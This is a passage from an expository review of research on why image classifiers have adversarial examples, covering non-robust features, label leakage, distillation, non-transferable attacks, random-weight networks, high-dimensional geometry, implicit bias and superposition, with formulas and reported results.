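To a person, the new training set looks like slightly altered pictures with wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment with an ℓ2 budget of 3 on restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects.

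| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test pictures | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked pictures, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With random targets, a picture's visible content gives almost no information about its label, so a network that used only that content would score about 10% on CIFAR-10. With fixed targets, such a network would learn to give each class a shifted label, such as "horse" for a frog, and would score close to zero on the test set. The network trained on fixed targets scored 43.7%, and it gave the shifted label on only 16.2% of test pictures.

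The result depended on attacking an ordinary network. When Ilyas and colleagues made the fixed-target pictures by attacking a robust network instead, the new network classified only 5.8% of test pictures correctly and gave 65.5% the shifted label. The small perturbations had not changed the robust network's features enough to outweigh the visible content.

The fixed-target experiment also answers Goh's objection to the definition. If attacks changed only features like C, the predictive part of the mixture, A, would stay the same and become associated with the wrong class, so the new network would fail on normal pictures. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agree with Goh that the definition is too broad, but point out that the experiment rules out this case.

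The networks also did well on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later, with 55% accuracy for random targets and 44% for fixed ones. The result therefore probably doesn't depend on a peculiarity of the usual test set.

In *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki repeated the experiment with other networks and attacks. With ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 77.1% for random targets and 42.8% for fixed ones. With ℓ∞ attacks, it was 77.2% and 51.5%. With attacks that changed a few pixels, it was 54.9% for random targets but only 16.8% for fixed ones.

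### Why this is evidence against overfitting

Suppose the original network had overfitted to a pattern that was common among the horses in its training set only by chance. An attacker could add that pattern to a picture of a frog, and the network would classify it as a horse. A new network trained on the relabelled pictures would learn to associate the pattern with the label "horse". It would then do badly on the test set, where the pattern doesn't predict the label. Engstrom and colleagues use this argument to distinguish "bugs" from useful features. The new networks did well on test pictures, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also predict the label in new data.

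The experiment doesn't measure how much of the vulnerability these patterns cause. A perturbation can contain both a pattern that generally predicts the label and one that does so only by chance in the training sample. The new network could benefit from the general pattern even if the chance pattern was mostly responsible for fooling the original network. The attacks also alter each picture until the original network strongly classifies it as the target, so the patterns may be much stronger in the altered pictures than in ordinary photographs, and unusually easy to learn.

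Engstrom and colleagues claim only that useful, non-robust features are at least partly responsible for adversarial examples. They accept that overfitting can also produce them, and Preetum Nakkiran had constructed some from which a new network learns nothing useful. They conclude that reducing overfitting won't be enough to prevent them, because an accurate network may still rely on features that an attacker can change.

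This explanation also fits Schmidt and colleagues' finding that robust learning needs more data. Robust training discards the non-robust features, so each picture provides less usable information. Ilyas and colleagues argue that a network should therefore need more pictures.

### Why attacks transfer

Networks trained on different samples of the same kind of picture can learn the same useful features, because those features are not specific to one sample. A perturbation that changes such a feature should fool all the networks that learned it, and often make them give the same wrong answer. This would explain why attacks transferred between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST.

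Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five network designs. They trained each one on the fixed-target pictures made by attacking a ResNet-50, and measured its accuracy on normal test pictures. They also trained each design on the original data and measured how often attacks made against the ResNet-50 fooled it. The designs that learned more from the perturbations were also fooled more often by the transferred attacks. Shared features would produce this pattern, but five designs are a small sample, and some other difference between them could explain both results.

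### Two ways to measure distance

Ilyas and colleagues also studied a mathematical example in which non-robust features come from a mismatch between two measures of distance. Inputs with label $y$ follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $y\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the data vary in each direction. The learner estimates both and classifies an input $x$ by the sign of $x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Dividing by the covariance means that the learner in effect measures distance in units of the data's own variation:

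$$d_\Sigma(x, x') = \sqrt{(x-x')^\top\, \Sigma^{-1} (x-x')}.$$

An attacker's ℓ2 budget instead sets the same limit on step length in every direction. A step of 0.1 in A or B has the same ℓ2 length, but it is only 0.025 standard deviations of the noise in A and 3.3 in B. B is non-robust because a step with a small ℓ2 length is large relative to B's noise, and the classifier's response depends on that relative size.

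The mismatch also determines how much an attack raises the learner's loss. Ilyas and colleagues let the attacker make perturbations of any size but subtract a penalty for larger ones, with strength $C$. If the data's variances in $d$ separate directions are $v_1, \dots, v_d$, the attack raises the loss by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{C v_i}{C v_i - 1}\right)^2 - d,$$

provided that every $C v_i$ is greater than 1. For a fixed total variance, this is smallest when all directions have the same variance, so that the two measures of distance agree up to scale. With two directions and $C v_i = 4$ in both, the increase is about 1.6. If the values are 6 and 2 instead, the total is the same but the increase is about 3.4.

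Adversarial training in this example leaves the estimated mean unchanged but makes the learner act as if the data varied more than they do. For small budgets, the learned variance in a direction with true variance $v$ is

$$v_{\text{robust}} = \frac{v}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{v}{\lambda} + \frac{v^2}{4}},$$

where $1/\lambda$ grows from zero as the attacker's budget increases. This hardly affects directions with a large variance, but it can greatly increase a small one. As an illustration, take $1/\lambda = 0.01$ in the example with A and B. The learned variance of A stays at about 16, while that of B rises from 0.0009 to about 0.013. The classifier's weight on B falls from 44 to 3. Its accuracy drops from 94% to 82% on ordinary inputs, but rises from 8% to 69% under attack.

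The loss of clean accuracy here comes from ignoring useful information. This loss is not inevitable for every kind of data. Ilyas and colleagues give a similar example in which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust, but ordinary training finds a vulnerable one. They call adversarial vulnerability a human phenomenon because people choose the measure of distance. A network trained only for accuracy has no information about which changes people consider small.

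### Robust features can leak into perturbations

A network might learn from the relabelled pictures without using non-robust features. Suppose a visible feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. If the targets are random, the feature at first has no correlation with the new labels. The attack then shifts it by 0.1 towards the target in every picture, which creates a weak correlation. A new network could learn the visible feature from this correlation and use it to classify normal test pictures, where the correlation is much stronger.

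*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured how much this could contribute. Goh took ten robust features from a linear classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and trained a new linear classifier on the relabelled pictures using only those features. The new classifier scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set with random targets and 6.81% with fixed targets, compared with 10% for guessing.

Goh describes the first result as 23.5% "out of 88%", but 88% appears to be the figure for restricted ImageNet. Ilyas and colleagues reported a comparable figure of 63.3% for CIFAR-10, so leakage could account for a larger share of the random-target result than Goh's comparison suggests. The 23.5% is also a lower limit, because a classifier with more complex robust features might do better. In a control experiment, Ilyas and colleagues made the random-target pictures by attacking a robust network, and a new network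 trained on them scored a similar 25.2% on the test set.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that they designed the fixed-target experiment partly to deal with leakage. Every cat is labelled "deer", and a shift of 0.1 is too small to reverse a robust feature, so a classifier that relied on the visible features would still get the wrong answer. Goh agrees that the fixed-target result is sounder and found no evidence of leakage there. The fixed-target result of 43.7% is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3%.

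### Learning from another network's mistakes

A network can also learn from wrong labels when nobody has altered the pictures. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data. It classified 63.1% of test pictures correctly. Wallace then used it to relabel the training set and kept only the 18,768 pictures it mislabelled. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these pictures, with their wrong labels, reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test set.

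The pictures can even come from a different task. Wallace trained a network on MNIST digits and had it label the clothes in Fashion-MNIST, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothes with these labels recognised 91% of MNIST digits, and 94.5% after Wallace adjusted the brightness and contrast of the clothes to match MNIST.

Wallace argues that all these results, including the relabelling experiments, are forms of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another from its answers. The labels come from a trained network, so even the wrong ones contain information about how that network classifies pictures.

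Engstrom and colleagues accept much of this description but disagree with the conclusion. They argue that a new network with a different design can't copy the old one's weights, so it must be learning similar features. If those features failed on new pictures, the new network would fail too. They suggest that Wallace's first network may have associated green backgrounds with frogs and so classified a horse on grass as a frog. A new network could learn the same association, which would help it recognise real frogs.

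Distillation is therefore compatible with the idea that networks use predictive features, but it weakens the evidence that those features must be non-robust. A predictive feature could be something like a green background, which is easy to see and which a small perturbation can't remove. The fixed-target experiment is different because the experimenters assigned labels by a rule that made the visible content misleading, so the new network could learn the correct classes only from the perturbation.

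### A theory of learning from perturbations

The theory of Kumano and colleagues describes how a perturbation can contain this information. They considered a network with one hidden layer, trained for an unlimited time on two classes of pictures that are almost at right angles to each other as vectors. Earlier work had shown that such a network makes the same decisions as a linear function,

$$f(z) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lambda_n\, y_n\, (x_n \cdot z),$$

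where $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the training pictures, $y_n$ their labels and $\lambda_n$ positive weights. It compares a new picture $z$ with every training picture and adds up their labels, with more weight for closer matches. The most damaging ℓ2 attack towards a target $t$ moves along the gradient of this function:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\, t\, \frac{\sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n}{\big\|\sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n\big\|}.$$

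The perturbation looks like noise but is a weighted sum of the training pictures, with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other.

Now train a second network on the attacked pictures, with the targets $t_n$ as labels. If the conditions still hold, its decisions follow

$$f_{\text{new}}(z) = \frac{\sum_n \lambda'_n\, t_n\, (x_n \cdot z)}{\sum_n \lambda'_n} + \varepsilon\,\frac{f(z)}{\big\|\sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n\big\|},$$

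where $\lambda'_n$ are the second network's weights. The left-hand term comes from the visible pictures and their wrong labels, and the right-hand term is the first network's function multiplied by a positive number. With random targets, the wrong labels tend to cancel out. For a test picture that slightly resembles all the training pictures, the left-hand term grows no faster than $d/N$ and the right-hand one like $d/\sqrt{N}$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. With enough training pictures, the two networks therefore agree. They may disagree on a picture that closely resembles a few training pictures and has little in common with the rest.

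The theory also covers perturbations added to random noise instead of real images, but it held only partly on real data. Networks trained on noise perturbed within an ℓ2 budget reached 27.9% accuracy on MNIST and 30.2% on Fashion-MNIST, but 10.2% on CIFAR-10, which is no better than guessing.

Kumano and colleagues made the theory's relevance to overfitting clearer by testing it on random inputs with random labels, which left nothing to learn except the training examples themselves. They trained a network on these examples, used attacks on it to perturb noise, and trained a second network only on the perturbed noise. With 10,000 dimensions and 10,000 noise samples, the second network gave 99% of the original examples their random labels. In a smaller test by Wallace, with 32 random points in two dimensions, the second network recovered 23 of the 32 random labels.

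Perturbations can therefore pass on memorised labels as well as useful features. The second network's ability to learn from them shows only that they contain information about the first network. Its accuracy on new photographs is the evidence against overfitting, because memorised random labels would not have improved that accuracy.

The theory's conditions are far from those of the CIFAR-10 experiments. The theory requires any two training pictures to be so close to perpendicular that 50,000 pictures with 3,072 values each can't all satisfy the condition. It also limits perturbations to a size of order $\sqrt{d/N}$, where $d$ is the number of values per picture and $N$ is the number of training pictures. Experiments typically allow perturbations of order $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 220 times larger for 50,000 pictures. For labels that are always wrong, as in the fixed-target experiment, Kumano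 and colleagues had to assume that ordinary classifiers focus on non-robust features, which is part of what the experiment is supposed to show.

A follow-up, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024), removes the condition on the data. It proves that, for wide two-layer networks, perturbations contain enough information about the classes for a new network to learn from them.

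### Are non-robust features real features?

Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer argued in the same discussion that non-robust features are one case of a more general problem. Models learn superficial regularities that hold in both the training and test pictures, and they make mistakes when these regularities change. For example, a network can learn to classify photographs from their high-frequency part alone, the fine variation between neighbouring pixels that people barely notice. An attacker can change such regularities deliberately, but noise or fog can also disrupt them. Hendrycks and Gilmer wanted researchers to study many kinds of change instead of concentrating on small perturbations.

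Engstrom and colleagues agree that models should withstand much more than small perturbations, and they see the high-frequency result as more evidence that networks use features people can't interpret. But they point out that most researchers had seen sensitivity to noise as a defect that would disappear as models improved. If the sensitivity comes from useful features, more accurate models may still have it.

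Li and colleagues object more directly that a pattern can be useful for classification without being a real property of the object. A network can learn to associate a meaningless mark with a class if the mark appears in enough training pictures with that label. They propose that a real feature should also be useful to networks that learn without labels.

Li and colleagues compared ordinary labelled training with three such methods. Contrastive learning teaches a network to represent two altered copies of one picture similarly. Masked image modelling trains a network to fill in hidden parts of a picture, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise. They trained networks by each method on pictures matched to either a robust or an ordinary classifier, using the procedure of Ilyas and colleagues. They then trained a simple linear classifier on each network's learned representations and tested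 it on normal pictures. Relative usefulness is this test accuracy divided by the accuracy of the same method trained on the original pictures.

On CIFAR-10, the robust features had a relative usefulness of at least 0.791 with every method, while the non-robust features scored as low as 0.307. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small pictures in 200 classes, the non-robust features scored 0.645 with labelled training but only 0.141 with a diffusion model. The robust features scored 0.880 with labelled training and 0.861 with the diffusion model.

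Attacks also transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method. On this view, networks share weaknesses partly because researchers train them the same way, not only because the pictures contain the same features.

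The low scores may instead be due to how the non-robust pictures were made. Most of what is visible in them comes from randomly chosen starting pictures and has no connection with the labels. Learning without labels does little to favour a faint pattern over the visible object, so the representation may leave the pattern out. A linear classifier trained on that representation would then do badly, even if the pattern predicted the class. The results are clear evidence that the methods learn different things from these pictures, but weaker evidence that the non-robust features are meaningless.

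The question of overfitting depends only on whether a feature predicts the labels of new pictures, and Li and colleagues also found that non-robust features did this when networks learned from labels. Kumano and colleagues cite work by Springer and colleagues suggesting that robust and non-robust features may be entangled. If so, it may be impossible to remove the features that attackers exploit without losing some that people would want a classifier to use.

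## Which adversarial examples fit neither explanation?

If the features view is right, attacks should often transfer, and a new network should be able to learn from the altered pictures. If an attack exploits memorised labels, other networks that fitted the same training set should share some of the weakness. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that meet neither expectation.

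### Attacks that fool only one network

Ordinary targeted PGD follows the gradient towards the target class, and Nakkiran suspected that it picks up predictive patterns on the way. Photographs of planes usually have a blue background, for example, so an attack that turns a dog into a plane may also make the picture bluer. To prevent this, Nakkiran trained ten extra ResNet-18 networks, $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$, on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. For a picture $x$ with true label $y$ and target $t$, the new attack on a network $f$ minimises

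$$L(f, x+\delta, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x+\delta, y).$$

The left-hand term is low when $f$ gives the target label, and the right-hand term is low when the ten other networks still give the true label. A pattern that leads all the networks to predict "plane" would raise the right-hand term, so the attack has to find a change that affects $f$ alone.

Nakkiran tested these attacks on a newly trained ResNet-18 that was not used to make them. Nakkiran also repeated Ilyas and colleagues' fixed-target experiment, training a new network on attacked pictures with shifted labels. The perturbation limits were 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 2.5 under ℓ2.

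| Attack | Success against the attacked network | Success against a fresh network | New network gives the correct label | New network gives the shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new attack fooled its target network almost as often as PGD did, but hardly ever fooled a newly trained one. A network trained on the resulting images learned the shifted labels from their visible content.

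Wrong labels or chance patterns in the training set don't explain these examples well either. All the networks trained on CIFAR-10, so they were all exposed to any such flaw. The weak spots seem to depend on chance details of a single training run, such as the starting weights. This could still count as overfitting in a loose sense, if each network differs in how it classifies images that lie between the training pictures. But cleaning the dataset would probably not prevent these weak spots.

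Engstrom and colleagues reply that the features account never excluded such cases. They also see Nakkiran's result as further evidence that attacks transfer because of shared features, since the change that stopped the attacks from transferring also stopped a new network from learning from them.

Ilyas et al. reject the suggestion that PGD adds only a trace of predictive features, because their new networks gave the correct label more often than the shifted one. The same was true in Nakkiran's ℓ2 experiment with ordinary PGD, but not in his ℓ∞ experiment. Nakkiran concludes that ordinary PGD finds features, but accidental weak spots are also abundant. Nobody has measured how much each contributes to a typical attack.

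Nakkiran's other example fits the overfitting explanation. The task is to tell all-white squares from all-black ones, with pixel values of +1 or −1, random pixel noise of up to 0.1 and 10% wrong labels. A linear classifier can solve it perfectly under ℓ∞ attacks of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these squares. The network was robust after a single pass through the data, but once it had fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel value was enough to fool it on almost every test square.

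A change of 0.01 is too small to turn one noisy square into another, because the noise alone makes some pixels differ by almost 0.2. So the attacker can't be moving test squares onto mislabelled training squares. Fitting the wrong labels must have made the network give wrong answers over a much wider region, as it did with Paleka and Sanyal's small network.

### Networks with random weights

A network with random weights has memorised nothing and learned no features, but a tiny, well-chosen step can still change its answer. The reason is easiest to see in a linear classifier. Suppose the input $x$ has $d$ values, and each weight is a random number with mean 0 and variance $1/d$. The weight vector $w$ then has a length close to 1. Positive and negative contributions to the score mostly cancel, which leaves a typical score of about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$. The distance to the boundary is therefore

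$$\frac{|w \cdot x|}{\|w\|} \approx \frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

This is about 1.8% of the ℓ2 length of a CIFAR-10 picture, and about 0.26% of the ℓ2 length of a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

Earlier theorems had extended this result to random networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. Many image classifiers are instead convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that random convolutional networks also have adversarial examples at a distance of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, provided that most pixel values are not close to zero. A single gradient step finds one with a probability of at least 95%.

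Their proof relies on three properties that such a network has with high probability. Its output at $x$ is no larger than some constant $a$, its gradient there has a length of at least $C$, and the gradient changes by no more than $C/3$ within a distance of $2a/C$. Following the gradient for that distance therefore changes the output by at least

$$\frac{2a}{C} \times \frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3},$$

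which is more than $a$, so the output changes sign. The distance $2a/C$ stays the same as the number of pixels grows, while the length of the picture increases.

The theorem assumes a network with a fixed number of layers, each not much wider than the one before. It also assumes a smooth activation function. This excludes the standard ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, but Daniely and Mehalel expect a similar result to hold for it.

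These theorems have limited relevance to trained networks. An untrained network's answers are arbitrary, so an attack that changes one hasn't caused a mistake. Its output is also close to zero, whereas training pushes the output for each training picture well to the correct side of zero. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, point out that results about random weights can't account for adversarial examples in trained networks. The theorems also don't explain transfer. Two independent random linear classifiers have almost perpendicular weight vectors, so a step that changes the answer of one hardly affects the other.

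Theorems about random-weight networks are compatible with the features view, which is about what a network learns, because they show that a network can be sensitive to small input changes before it learns anything.

### High-dimensional geometry

Some theorems go further and claim that adversarial examples are inevitable for every classifier. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, examine a result of this kind by Shafahi and colleagues. It treats pictures as points in a cube with one dimension per pixel value. Suppose that the classifier assigns less than half the cube to a class, and that the density of the class's pictures never exceeds $U$. The probability that one of its pictures is misclassified, or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of $\varepsilon$, is then at least

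$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

If the class fills the cube evenly, $U = 1$, and with $\varepsilon = 2$ all but about 3 in 10 million of its pictures are vulnerable. By comparison, two random points in a cube with CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions are typically about 23 apart.

Real pictures occupy only a tiny part of the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues enclosed each class of a dataset in a box aligned with its main directions of variation. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average box had a volume of about $e^{-0.8n}$, where $n$ is the number of pixel values. The density $U$ must then be at least $e^{2458}$, and the theorem gives no guarantee for $\varepsilon$ below about 28, which is more than the typical distance between random points in the cube. At higher resolutions, the boxes filled an even smaller fraction of the cube. The researchers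 had too few photographs to measure the volumes directly, so they used many altered copies of each one, but the result is so far from meeting the theorem's requirements that this hardly affects the conclusion.

They then tested the effect of resolution by training 192 networks on pictures of seeds, food and AI-generated scenes at four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. For the most robust network at each size, they measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed for attacks to succeed 90% of the time. At the largest size, this change was about six times smaller for food and over 20 times smaller for the generated scenes.

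Larger pictures can be easier or harder to attack, depending on how the change is measured. For food, the typical change per pixel value fell from 4.5 brightness steps in the smallest pictures to 1.9 in the largest. But the largest pictures have 39 times as many pixel values, so the total ℓ2 length of the change rose from about 2.0 to 5.2. An attacker with a fixed ℓ2 limit would therefore have had more trouble with the larger pictures.

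Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also use geometry to explain why targeted attacks cost little more than untargeted ones. If each class occupies at least a share $V_0$ of the cube, forcing a chosen label adds an ℓ2 length of only about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V_0)}{\pi}},$$

whatever the number of pixels. This is 0.86 for ten equal classes and 1.48 for 1,000. The theorem needs the same unrealistic limit on density, but the experiments partly agree with it. Averaged over targets, targeted attacks on the seed pictures needed 3.8 times the mean squared change of untargeted ones at the smallest size and 2.3 times at the largest. The ratio also fell for food, from 3.6 to 2.6, but showed no steady trend for the generated scenes.

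The inevitability theorem's assumptions fail for photographs. If they held, the theorem would compete with the features view, because even a classifier that used only robust features would be vulnerable. As it is, the effect of resolution is compatible with both, because more pixels give an attacker more places to make small changes, and those changes may still affect predictive features. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect comes from geometry, the data or the networks.

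### Training can miss a robust solution

Gradient descent sometimes finds a network that is accurate but not robust, even though a network that is both exists for the same data. Researchers call a training method's tendency to find some solutions rather than others its implicit bias. Frei and colleagues proved that this bias can make a network vulnerable to adversarial examples even when all the training labels are correct and the network classifies new inputs well.

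In their setting, the inputs form $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions. Each cluster has one label, and its centre $\mu_j$ has length $\sqrt{d}$. The centres are almost perpendicular to one another. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units can handle such data robustly by using one unit per cluster:

$$N(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} y_j\, \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{4\,\mu_j \cdot x}{d} - 2\right).$$

At the centre of cluster $j$, the cluster's own unit outputs $4 - 2 = 2$. The other units receive about −2 and stay off, so small changes in the direction of any other cluster have no effect. Frei and colleagues proved that, for almost any input, changing this network's answer requires a perturbation longer than $\sqrt{d}/8$.

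Training does not lead there. With common losses, once the training loss is low enough, continued training moves the weights towards a stationary point of the problem

$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \qquad \text{with } y_i N(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every training example } i.$$

Training favours small weights that still fit every example with some margin, and so it favours units that serve many clusters at once. For example, if 50 perpendicular clusters share a label, one ReLU unit pointing along the sum of their centres can fit them all with about a seventh of the total squared weight that 50 separate units would need.

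The resulting network behaves much like the linear classifier $w \cdot x$ with $w = \frac{1}{d}\sum_j y_j \mu_j$. It responds to all the cluster directions at once, and an attacker can change the input along all of them together. With $d = 10{,}000$ dimensions and $k = 100$ clusters, half with each label, an input at a cluster's centre has length 100 and a score of 1 or −1. The gradient has length $\sqrt{k/d} = 0.1$, so a step of length 10 brings the score to zero. That step changes the input along each of the 100 cluster directions by only 1% of a centre's length. From the same point, it would take a step of length 50 to bring the output of the network with one unit per cluster to zero.

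In general, the attack needs a perturbation of length of order $\sqrt{d/k}$, so the trained network becomes relatively more vulnerable as the number of clusters grows. The same perturbation, up to sign, works on almost every input and on every network that this kind of training can reach, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Adding more units doesn't help. Bubeck and Sellke's law suggests that robust fitting may need a larger network, but in this setting the network already has enough parameters to be robust, and training still doesn't find a robust solution.

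*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) had proved a similar result, but only for attacks on training examples. *Feature Averaging* (2024) studies how the weights develop during gradient descent in a related setting, and finds that each hidden unit learns a weighted average of useful features. It argues that this averaging is a key cause of vulnerability in deep networks.

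The result depends on the network's design as well as the training method. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, proved that in the setting of Frei and colleagues, replacing ReLU with a polynomial version makes training produce a network that is both accurate and robust.

Implicit bias adds to the features view by explaining how training can produce a non-robust feature. Each cluster direction predicts a label and is robust on its own, but the network averages these directions into a useful feature that a small perturbation can reverse. This challenges any version of the features view in which the data alone make an accurate network vulnerable. It's unclear how much averaging contributes to the vulnerability of large image classifiers, because photographs don't form neat, perpendicular clusters and the proofs only cover networks with one hidden layer.

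### Superposition

Another account concerns how networks store features. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often treat a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activity. A layer with $n$ units can hold only $n$ perpendicular directions, but if most features are absent from most inputs, the network can represent more than $n$ features by letting their directions overlap. This is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, which means that one feature's presence slightly changes the apparent strength of others.

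Suppose a network stores three features, fur, wheels and feathers, in two dimensions:

$$f_{\text{fur}} = (1,\, 0), \qquad f_{\text{wheels}} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad f_{\text{feathers}} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

The directions are 120 degrees apart, and the inner product of any two is −0.5. To store an input, the network multiplies each direction by the strength of its feature and adds the results to get a point $h$. To recover a feature, it takes the inner product of $h$ with that feature's direction and sets the result to zero if it is negative.

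| Strength in the input (fur, wheels, feathers) | Stored point $h$ | Recovered strength (fur, wheels, feathers) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a single feature perfectly, because it sets the interference of −0.5 to zero. Errors appear only when features occur together, which is rare in ordinary data, but an attacker can cause these errors on purpose. In the third row, adding a little of both wheels and feathers halves the recovered strength of fur, even though the fur in the input hasn't changed and neither addition shows up in the output. If the three features had perpendicular directions, the recovered strength of fur would still be 1.

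The effect grows as the network packs in more features. For an ℓ2 budget of $\varepsilon$ spread over the other features, the largest possible change to the inner product for feature $i$ is

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_{j \neq i} (f_i \cdot f_j)^2}.$$

This is about $0.71\varepsilon$ in the example. If 100 features of unit length share 20 dimensions as evenly as possible, it is $2\varepsilon$. An attacker can repeat the attack at each layer of a deep network, because the false activity in one layer becomes the input to the next.

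Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this account, which Elhage and colleagues had proposed in 2022. They first trained 30 small networks to store and recover 100 features in 20 dimensions, as in the example. Such networks represent more features when the features are rarer, so Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by changing how often features occurred. They then attacked the networks with an ℓ2 budget of 10% of the average input length. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dropped when a network arranged its features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

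Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse effect and found that adversarial training on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs reduced superposition. Ordinary networks had about twice as much interference between features as robust ones. Some robust networks were less vulnerable than expected from their superposition, and they suggest that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

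Nobody can measure superposition directly in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few active features. More superposition should make this reconstruction harder. They compared ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. Autoencoders with the same number of active features reconstructed the activity of more robust networks more accurately.

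Attacked pictures also activated more of these features. In the last group of layers, clean pictures activated 126 on average, and PGD-attacked pictures activated 351. A one-step attack raised that average only to 128, although it had a larger effect than PGD in the earliest layers.

The evidence from the small networks is causal, because Gorton and Lewis changed superposition and observed the effect on robustness. The evidence from ResNet-18 is weaker. They found no other reason why a robust network's activity should be easier to reconstruct, but the network may respond to smoother, simpler patterns. Attacked pictures might also activate more features because they contain signs of both the true class and the wrong one, as the features view predicts. Gorton and Lewis accept that they can't say how much superposition contributes in real networks, though they consider it a possible primary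 cause.

### Do networks drop non-robust features?

Gorton and Lewis did not explain why adversarial training reduces superposition. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes networks stop representing non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to fit into the same space.

Elimadi used the same kind of small network, with 100 features and 20 dimensions. In a first experiment, all the features were alike, and adversarial training made the network drop more of them than ordinary training did. The dropped features tended to be those that interfered most with the others. In the main experiment, Elimadi decided in advance which features were robust, multiplying the values of 30 strong features by 6 and those of 70 weak features by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of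 rarity tested. At the two levels where features were rarest, an ordinarily trained network dropped none.

The way Elimadi built the data makes this result less surprising. The attack budget was 10% of the average input length, or five to seven times the largest value a weak feature could take, so a network could hardly recover such a feature under attack. The strong features also dominated the loss, so dropping the weak ones increased it only slightly. In a classifier, losing a faint but predictive pattern can hurt performance much more. Elimadi also left out levels of rarity at which the two kinds of training gave similar results, and notes that the experiment only approximates classification.

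Superposition and non-robust features mostly explain adversarial examples at different levels, despite the title of Gorton and Lewis's paper. The non-robust features explanation concerns which patterns a network uses, and superposition concerns how the network stores them. Elimadi's proposal connects the two directly.

The features and interference views could still differ on what a perturbation contains. On the features view, an attack adds patterns that predict the target class. On the interference view, an attack can work through features whose only connection to the target class is that their directions overlap. Gorton and Lewis explain the relabelling experiments by suggesting that such attacks contain overlapping combinations of useful features. For a new network to learn the correct classes from these attacks, different networks would have to store their features in similar ways. Interference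 specific to one network could produce examples like Nakkiran's, which don't transfer, but nobody has tested this.

### Exponential misalignment

The accounts so far mostly concern what happens near a particular picture. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) consider all possible pictures that a network would classify as a cat with high confidence. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for cats. If it fills almost all of the space of pictures, any picture of a dog will be close to one that the network would classify as a cat.

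To sample the set, they started with random noise and changed it by gradient ascent until the network gave the chosen class a probability above 90%. They then measured the dimension of the collected samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ of the samples along their $D$ main directions:

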